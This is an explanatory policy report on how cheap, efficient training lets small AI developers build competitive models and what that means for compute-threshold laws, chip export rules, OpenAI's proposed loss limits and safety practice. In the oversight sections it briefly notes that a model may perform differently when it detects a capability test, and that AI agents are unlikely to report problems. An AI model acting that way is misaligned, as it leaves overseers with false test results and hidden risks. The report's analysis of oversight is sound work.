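Here i is the money spent, f_h converts money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p. Better chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a. Together, these improvements can cut costs quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

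A gain in compute efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same gain also lets every developer train a better model on its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and have usually reached more advanced ones by the time others can afford it.

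### Two budgets and a tenfold gain

Suppose a small developer spends $10 million on training compute, a large one spends $1 billion, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. The table shows how much each would have had to spend with the old method to get the same result.

| Who has the new method | Small developer | Large developer | Large developer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 million | $1 billion | 100 times |
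| Both | $100 million | $10 billion | 100 times |
| Only the small one | $100 million | $1 billion | 10 times |
| Only the large one | $10 million | $10 billion | 1,000 times |

When both developers have the method, anyone with $100 million can match the large developer's old model. The small developer would need a second tenfold gain to do so. If the large developer also had that gain, it would still have a hundredfold advantage.

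The effect on the models is smaller. With the scaling law used earlier and b = 0.05, a hundredfold advantage in compute lowers the reducible loss by about 21%, and a tenfold advantage lowers it by 11%. So if only the small developer has the method, cutting its larger rival's effective advantage from a hundredfold to tenfold, the gap in reducible loss roughly halves.

Magic's results look like the third row of the table, since its recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting private code while using about a fiftieth of the compute. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how efficiently they train models, so Magic may only have caught up with gains they already had. Pilz and colleagues expect private gains to favour large developers, which can hire more top researchers and have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019, but published almost nothing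 comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

The example also keeps both budgets fixed, and the leaders' budgets have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. For a small developer whose compute stayed the same, that growth would cancel out an exclusive tenfold gain in:

ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years

### Counting the developers

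Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers that had been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025.

| Country | Developers, with number of models | Total models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), NVIDIA (1) | 26 |
| China | Z.ai (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

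OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. The list is approximate because Epoch AI had to infer some models' compute from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that might have passed the threshold.

Many more countries appear at a lower threshold. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to count models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. By August 2026 it included 20 countries and territories, among them Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine. This count is generous, because a country can qualify through a single co-author's employer. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of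 frontier models.

Counting developers by compute also misses most of the small teams. Inkling used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Trinity Large and Magic's largest V5 model each used less than a fifth of that, and even DeepSeek V4 Pro fell just short. An efficient developer can therefore build a competitive model without appearing on the list.

Counting developers by their results gives a higher total, probably around 30. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis that found at least a dozen Chinese developers with internationally competitive models. In the United States, Arcee, Magic, Mirendil, Poolside, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab can all arguably compete with the best open-weight models. The rest are established American companies and a few developers in France and South Korea. A stricter standard would remove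 several developers from the count.

Far fewer developers compete with the best closed models. In Magic's mathematics test in September, only models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google beat Kimi K3, and all four companies were already on Epoch AI's 2025 list.

### What forecasters expected

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds. It assumes that the world's AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026. It then divides this training compute between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

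| Forecast for 2026 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year-end | 77 | 51–119 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year-end | 24 | 12–38 |
| New models with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute | 15 | 6–29 |

Their median forecast was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. Epoch AI counted 33 in mid-2025, almost exactly in line with that forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

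Both forecasts count models, and one developer can release several. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list averaged 2.75 models each. At that rate, 77 models would come from 28 developers, and the forecast's range would correspond to 19 to 43 developers. This estimate is rough because the average will rise if established companies keep adding models faster than new companies arrive.

Kumar and Manning expect the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 165 by the end of 2028, but the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute to stay at 14 to 16 a year. This fits the argument about access and performance, because the number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing while the number near the largest stays about the same.

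### What limits entry when headcount does not

The world has plenty of chips for small projects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Even if each of Arcee's 2,048 B300s counts as three H100s, Arcee used less than 0.04% of that capacity.

AI chips are hard for small teams to get access to. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of these companies also train their own models, so a startup may have to rent from a competitor. Supply is also hard to expand, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. Teams without long contracts are more exposed when shortages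 push up rental prices.

Public clusters could help some newcomers, but they are very unevenly distributed. Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, while South Asia had 2, according to Stanford HAI.

Experienced people remain scarce too. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Smaller teams partly offset the scarcity, because the same pool of experts can staff more of them. But a company with one pretraining researcher depends heavily on that person's judgement, and the leading companies can pay a lot to hire someone who has shown good judgement.

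Even a company that can train a good model needs to earn money from it before the price falls. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Suppose a company sells the same amount of model use every year, starting at a rate of r dollars a year, and its price falls smoothly at the slowest of those rates. Its total revenue, however long it keeps selling, would be:

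r ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.46 r

It would earn 89% of that in the first year. To recover $20 million, its sales would have to start at about $44 million a year, even without counting the cost of serving the model. Growing use would improve these figures, but a company with an open-weight model also has to compete with anyone who hosts a copy.

A company that starts late also has less of the customer feedback that helped Cursor. It has to find users while its model is still competitive, and a specialised product may be the easiest way to do that. In July 2026, Arcee took on one specialised project, joining the US Energy Department to build a model for scientific research, Mint reported.

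### The US rule on renting chips

Chinese developers face a further limit because they can't legally buy the most advanced American chips without a US licence. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also covers sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that renting the chips in another country fell outside the export rules, because a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its customer.

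BIS restricted this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and also covers customers from several other countries, including Russia and Iran.

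A chip's processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750. At the speed DeepSeek achieved when pretraining V3, 750 chips could complete a run the size of Trinity Large's in:

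1.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 3.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or 59 days

A run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's would take over 14 months. The threshold therefore allows a small pretraining run with little reinforcement learning, but not a large one. Dividing the work among several sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres.

A company can still apply to exceed the limit, and BIS will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that providers already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so their deadline is mid-February 2027. Chinese companies may also be able to buy some advanced chips directly. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licence applications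 for these sales, though it attached strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule may also be hard to defend or enforce. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers. Smuggling is another problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exception for some American companies.

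If the rule works and Chinese companies train fewer large models, small teams elsewhere will have fewer strong open-weight models to start from. This could hurt American startups, since Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab both used Moonshot's Kimi models.

### Who pays for the new companies

NVIDIA has made large investments in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Mint. NVIDIA can benefit even if these companies never earn much from their models, because they need chips for training and other businesses need chips to run the models they release. NVIDIA therefore has a reason to fund companies that ordinary investors might reject, but its funding also leaves several newcomers dependent on the same supplier for hardware and money.

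Venture capitalists have been more reluctant. Many doubt that a company can earn enough from a model that anyone can download, and some worry about harming their existing investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, told Mint that he heard the second objection repeatedly while helping the company raise money. AI startups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but nearly two-thirds went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

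On 12 November 2026, Mirendil announced a $1 billion funding round led by Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital, with Google among the other investors. Mirendil argues that the size of a team no longer limits what it can build when agents do the hands-on work.

Before Mirendil announced its billion-dollar round, it spent less than $10 million on compute to train a base model that predicts code better than DeepSeek's. That spending is better evidence of low barriers than the size of the round. Arcee is another good example, since it had raised only $50 million in total. Many companies and universities could afford these sums, but far fewer employ people who have worked on large training runs.

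Staying competitive costs much more. Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month for compute. At that rate, $1 billion would last less than seven months. Mirendil is also training much larger models than its first. The size of its funding round suggests that the company and its investors expect the next stage to cost far more than the first. It may not need all the money, though, because startups often raise as much as they can while investors are enthusiastic. Few founders without senior experience at a leading laboratory could raise that much.

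### Whether competition is increasing

Customers already benefit from the larger number of open-weight models. Mint reports that many American companies have turned to Chinese open-weight models to reduce their AI bills, and that OpenAI and other American companies have recently cut prices for some of their high-end models. Lower costs and competition among companies that sell closed models probably contributed to those cuts too.

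Open weights also spread control more widely than cheaper training does. The example with two budgets assumed that developers could use only models they trained themselves. A company that downloads a model avoids most of the cost of training one, and the original developer can't take the copy back. The Decoder reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models are now based on Chinese models. Some of this spread may also strengthen the original developers' country. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make it cheaper to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, which generates more real-world data.

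Small developers have their best chance at tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvements were worth little. Language models may likewise become so good at sorting invoices that a business can simply choose the cheapest one. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling and expect smaller developers to catch up as the leaders approach it.

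In other work, even a small lead is valuable. A trading firm can profit from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a law firm may pay a lot for a better argument than its opponent's. Leading developers can also build their models into products that customers already use, which makes switching harder even after a competitor catches up.

Secrecy helps the leading companies stay ahead. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open source for only four, according to Stanford HAI. Small teams can still learn from technical reports and open weights, as Arcee did, but they have to rediscover whatever the leaders keep private.

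Successful newcomers may also stop being independent. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff in 2024, after Inflection had trained two of the models on Epoch AI's list. Such deals can give a good team the compute it lacks, but they reduce the number of companies competing with the largest ones.

Competition has increased much more in the market for good, inexpensive models than in the market for the best ones. A customer with routine work can choose among perhaps 30 developers, and if one raised its prices, many of its customers would switch to another. For the hardest work, customers can still choose among only a few companies, and no newcomer has yet shown that it can match them.

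## What small, fast developers mean for oversight

Lawmakers wrote the first rules for advanced AI with the few companies that have the strongest models in mind. Most of these rules apply only above a set amount of training compute, and some also set a revenue or spending threshold. Arcee, Magic and Mirendil have trained competitive models while staying well below most of these thresholds.

### Which developers the rules cover

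The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the size of its developer. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Developers of open-weight models have lighter duties below the threshold, but lose most of that relief above it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users.

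California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), all of these developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

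New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). In the text published by the New York State Senate, the clause that sets these fines names only large developers, so a smaller company above the compute line would have duties but face no fine under that clause.

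The original RAISE Act would have covered smaller developers. Its threshold was based on the cost of compute instead of revenue, and it included models distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. That could have applied to a startup that trained on a leading model's outputs. The amended definition leaves out the distillation clause.

No comparable federal law exists yet. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

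| Rule | Status | Training compute | Company test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |

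The federal bill also has a top tier, for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards continually, while developers in the middle tier would need only a yearly audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The June draft had used a $500 million revenue test, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argued in a statement from Obernolte's office that a spending test spares startups and focuses on the few companies with the most powerful models.

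Spending is a better test than revenue for a new laboratory, which may spend heavily for years before it sells much. But the bill requires a company to meet both tests, so one that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Reflection AI's compute contract alone would take it past the $1 billion spending test, but the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably still exclude it. The 6 · N · D estimate implies that a model the size of its Beam would need about 725 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, far more than any developer has reported using.

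### How far below the lines the models are

Magic calculated 6 · N · D for its own models and for the open-weight models it compared them with.

| Model | Estimated pretraining compute, FLOP | Share of the EU line | Share of the US lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic V5, largest run | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 3.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% | 6.6% |
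| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 9.7% |

Every model in the table is below both the EU and American thresholds. Trinity Large, at about 1.3 × 10²⁴, would be just below Magic's V5. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵, is the only model from a small company above the EU threshold on this estimate. It would need nine times as much compute to reach the American one.

The estimate leaves out attention, although the laws count all operations in a training run. Including attention would not change whether most of these models cross a legal threshold, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would cross the EU threshold if attention added 3.5% to its estimate.

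The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, although both state laws and the federal bill explicitly include it. They don't specify how to count attempts that the developer generates but discards. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so if a team trains on every attempt, counting generation raises its reinforcement learning total by a third. If it discards three out of four attempts, the total rises by 133%. A company near a threshold could be above or below it depending on how a regulator interprets the wording.

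Cursor's models show how much post-training can add. About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, and about 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. If the base model took as much as Kimi K2 (it probably took more), the totals are:

Composer 2: 3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Composer 2.5: 3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.15 = 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both are above the EU line, although the table puts the base model's predecessor at less than a third of it.

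The explanatory text of the EU's act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count toward training compute. The American texts mention fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not generating training text. For Trinity Large, counting the compute used to rewrite training text would add less than 8% to the pretraining total. Writing 8.3 trillion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 3 × 10⁹ × 8.3 × 10¹² ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP, and processing the original pages takes about as much again. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the writing alone would nearly double the total.

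None of these corrections would bring Magic's V5 pretraining near the American thresholds. The six runs that Magic lists, going back to V2 in 2024, total only 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The more serious problem is that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. V5 used a sixth of the compute of DeepSeek V4 Pro but predicts private code better. OpenAI also used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

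### Alternatives to a fixed compute line

The obvious repair is to move the line, but there are two reasons to move it and they point in opposite directions. If the aim is to cover every model above some level of capability, the line has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, it has to rise as the leaders' runs grow. Suppose efficiency triples every year, and the largest runs grow fivefold, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020:

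| Years from now | Line that follows a fixed capability | Line that follows the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

After two years the two lines differ by a factor of 225. The main objection to the falling line is that it would soon cover dozens of developers, most of whose models are no more dangerous than ones anyone can already download.

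American lawmakers have leaned towards raising the thresholds for oversight. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Commerce Department official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the thresholds, but the official could only raise them. The bill would also bar states from adding their own duties on frontier-model transparency, audits and incident reports. If it passes in this form, probably only Congress could extend those duties to an efficient small developer.

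From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. AGORA's copy of the law also includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and could need further legislation.

Another approach is to test what a model can do, which can identify a dangerous model however little it cost to develop. By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, had begun signing voluntary agreements with developers to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Trump administration was also considering compulsory clearance before release, which economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to the review of new drugs.

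Capability tests come late and can miss things. A developer has to finish most of the training before it learns which rules apply. A low score may mean that the testers didn't know how to draw out the model's full abilities, or that the model performed differently because it detected the test. If the weights are open, someone else can train the model further after it passes. A small company might also wait longer for clearance than Arcee spent on pretraining.

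Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that rules should apply to companies instead of models, for example companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company knows its budget in advance, and such rules can cover how it protects model weights and uses models internally, as well as what it releases. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers are close to this idea.

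Small teams are the strongest objection to rules that exempt small developers. Arcee's whole project cost 2% of $1 billion, and Mirendil's compute cost less than 1% of $1 billion. Supporters can reply that the leading companies usually reach a dangerous capability first, so regulators can learn from them and extend the rules before small developers catch up. But if small developers trail by about a year or less, as Arcee probably did, lawmakers would have little time to pass a law. The RAISE Act took over a year from Hochul's first signature to its effective date.

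Governments could also put duties on the companies that rent out chips, as the Commerce Department did for Chinese customers in November. Cloud companies already know who is renting a large cluster and for how long. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the number of GPUs needed to finish a run in 90 days is:

| Training compute | GPUs for a 90-day run |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 38,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,800 |
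| 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Magic's largest V5 run) | About 600 |

Very few customers rent 38,000 GPUs, so a cloud company could check each customer who does. Far more rent 600, for weather models, drug research, film rendering or serving someone else's language model, and the cloud company can't easily tell which of them are training a new model. Requiring cloud companies to check customers with training runs like Magic's would therefore mean monitoring a lot of unrelated work.

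### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that leading developers agree on limits based partly on how well their base models predict text. They would not pass the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would also agree on how to evaluate models past a limit and how to attack one another's safety arguments before anyone used the models.

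OpenAI's measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token in nats, on a held-out part of its own internal code. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In terms of probabilities, the step sounds small:

e^(−0.76) ≈ 47%

e^(−0.69) ≈ 50%

That is the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token. He doesn't know what the new abilities would be, and he thinks current methods of checking alignment will work less well on such models. He also thinks AI systems could rapidly improve pretraining as early as 2027.

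For overseeing small developers, a loss limit would have a clear advantage over a compute limit, because an efficient recipe helps a model stay under a compute limit but would bring it closer to a loss limit. A METR employee writing as Tenobrus, in a personal capacity, made a similar point in comments collected by thezvi. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency, which a compute limit doesn't account for. The test also takes little compute. Scoring a model with 50 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly eight GPU-hours.

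Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, responded by reporting that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's data, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test set. Suleyman called that a special case and suggested that other companies would need bits per byte and different test data. METR's Ajeya Cotra urged other companies to publish their scores too. Anthropic had not published one as of early December. It recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi thinks securities rules may make publication difficult until its quiet period ends on 14 December.

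Pachocki admits four weaknesses. Companies use different test data and training mixtures, the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it leaves out what happens after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Without knowing that minimum, it is hard to say how large an improvement a limit would allow. If perfect prediction of this code would still leave a loss of 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the avoidable loss. If the minimum is 0.65, the same drop removes 64%.

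Critics raised other concerns. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. thezvi also questions whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since the models improved in many other ways over the same period.

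A limit on loss leaves out post-training, which looks like its most damaging weakness. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its base model and put all its resources into reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a finished base model, as it did with Trinity Large. The limit would therefore need a second one covering post-training. Pachocki mentions "other measurements" but doesn't specify them.

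A single score also depends heavily on the subject tested. OpenAI's test uses code, so it would flag a coding specialist such as Mirendil-Base long before a model with a worrying knowledge of biology. Private test sets in several subjects would help, but if every developer had them, careless or dishonest developers could train on them. A neutral organisation could hold the data and run the tests, though companies would have to trust it with unreleased models.

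It's also unclear who would join. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. Small developers have little commercial reason to refuse now, because a limit set near the leaders' current level wouldn't bind them for some time. They might even welcome one that stopped the leaders from pulling further ahead. Getting a small team to comply would be harder once it reached the limit.

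### What small developers do about safety

Magic has gone further than most small developers in making public safety commitments. In 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies. Magic was the only one of the six young companies whose models are compared above, from Arcee to Thinking Machines Lab, on that list, though Mirendil had only just started. In its 2024 policy, Magic promised that once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it would run a full set of dangerous-capability tests before releasing them or developing them much further.

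In September 2026, Magic said it planned an updated policy covering conditions for release, safety requirements during reinforcement learning, and its approach to alignment research. It also described work on alignment training, including methods meant to bring out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. But its announcement includes no LiveCodeBench score for V5 and no results from dangerous-capability tests. Magic also said it will now scale up reinforcement learning on long tasks, aiming to automate AI research. A policy on safety during reinforcement learning would be much more useful if it were in place before that work starts.

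The others are hard to compare from public information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a regular index grading companies' safety practices, but the December 2025 edition covered eight larger developers and none of these six. Thinking Machines Lab has at least published a model card for Inkling, and California accepts a model card in place of a separate transparency report if it contains the required information.

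Having so few staff is enough to make some safety practices difficult. Thirteen people at Arcee worked on its models every day, so even one full-time safety researcher would have been a large commitment. Mirendil had one person on pretraining, so nobody else in that role could check the work independently. California's protection for whistleblowers is also a weaker safeguard at small developers, because fewer people are there to notice problems, and AI agents that do most of the work are unlikely to report them to a regulator.

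Short schedules also make oversight harder. If an outside group needed four weeks to test a model, the testing would take up nearly half of the 60 days in which Poolside trained and released Laguna S 2.1. The company could hand over an earlier version and keep training while the testers worked, but the results might not apply to the finished model. Trinity Large, for example, changed greatly between its January preview and April release. A team under pressure will be most tempted to cut work that doesn't affect benchmark scores, which usually includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

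Some useful measures take little effort, though. Before a training run, when nobody has yet promised investors a release date, a team can write down which results would make it delay the release. It can add public tests of dangerous capabilities to the software that already scores its checkpoints, and call in outside experts only if the scores rise sharply. A small team could write California's basic report in a day, since it requires little more than a contact address, the release date, the languages and outputs a model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions.

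Teams that do their own pretraining can also remove dangerous material from the data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and the filtering took less than 1% of the total compute. Filtering is especially valuable for open-weight models, because users can easily train away a model's refusals. However, the model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, and filtering would help much less against cyberattacks, which draw on the same skills as ordinary programming.

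### Whether more developers make AI safer

Many people think having more developers is itself a safeguard. If four companies control the most capable systems, a few executives, or a government with influence over them, can decide who may use those systems and for what. Independent developers give customers alternatives, and open weights let outside researchers examine a model without its maker's permission. In July 2026, NVIDIA signed an open letter supporting open models and asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", Mint reported. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in this position, but the case for having more developers doesn't depend on its motives.

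The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows why people worry about concentration. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the voluntary agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). No small developer signed, and standards written by six large companies could easily require resources that a company of 20 people doesn't have.

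Agreements get harder to keep as more developers have to join. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 74% with six developers (0.95⁶) and 21% with thirty (0.95³⁰). These figures are only illustrative because real companies influence one another. For example, one defection can give the others a reason to follow.

Small, fast developers matter for oversight because some AI leaders now say they want to slow down. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. His essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which suggests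 that even a willing company finds it hard to slow down alone.

An agreement to pause doesn't need to include every developer at first. If the leading companies stopped at some level of capability, the best open-weight developers would take perhaps half a year to reach it, and a company like Arcee closer to a year. A short pause could therefore work with only the leaders. A longer one would need the followers too, or the leaders would give up their position without preventing the capability from spreading. Followers might take longer than this, because they learn a great deal from stronger models and published methods, and a pause would give them less to copy. Or they might be faster, because they could still use the leaders' existing coding agents.

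Open weights make oversight harder because nobody can reverse a release. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A closed developer could comply by switching off its servers. An open-weight developer could stop distributing the files, but thousands of people might already have copies. The power would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it wouldn't cover any of the models in Magic's table unless post-training raised their totals at least tenfold.

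Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, generally supports open models but has warned that people could misuse them for cyber or biological attacks, Mint reported. The risk depends partly on how long defenders have to prepare. Open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so software companies can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. A small team that narrowed the gap to a few weeks would remove most of that time, even if it trained its model for less than $10 million and broke no rules.
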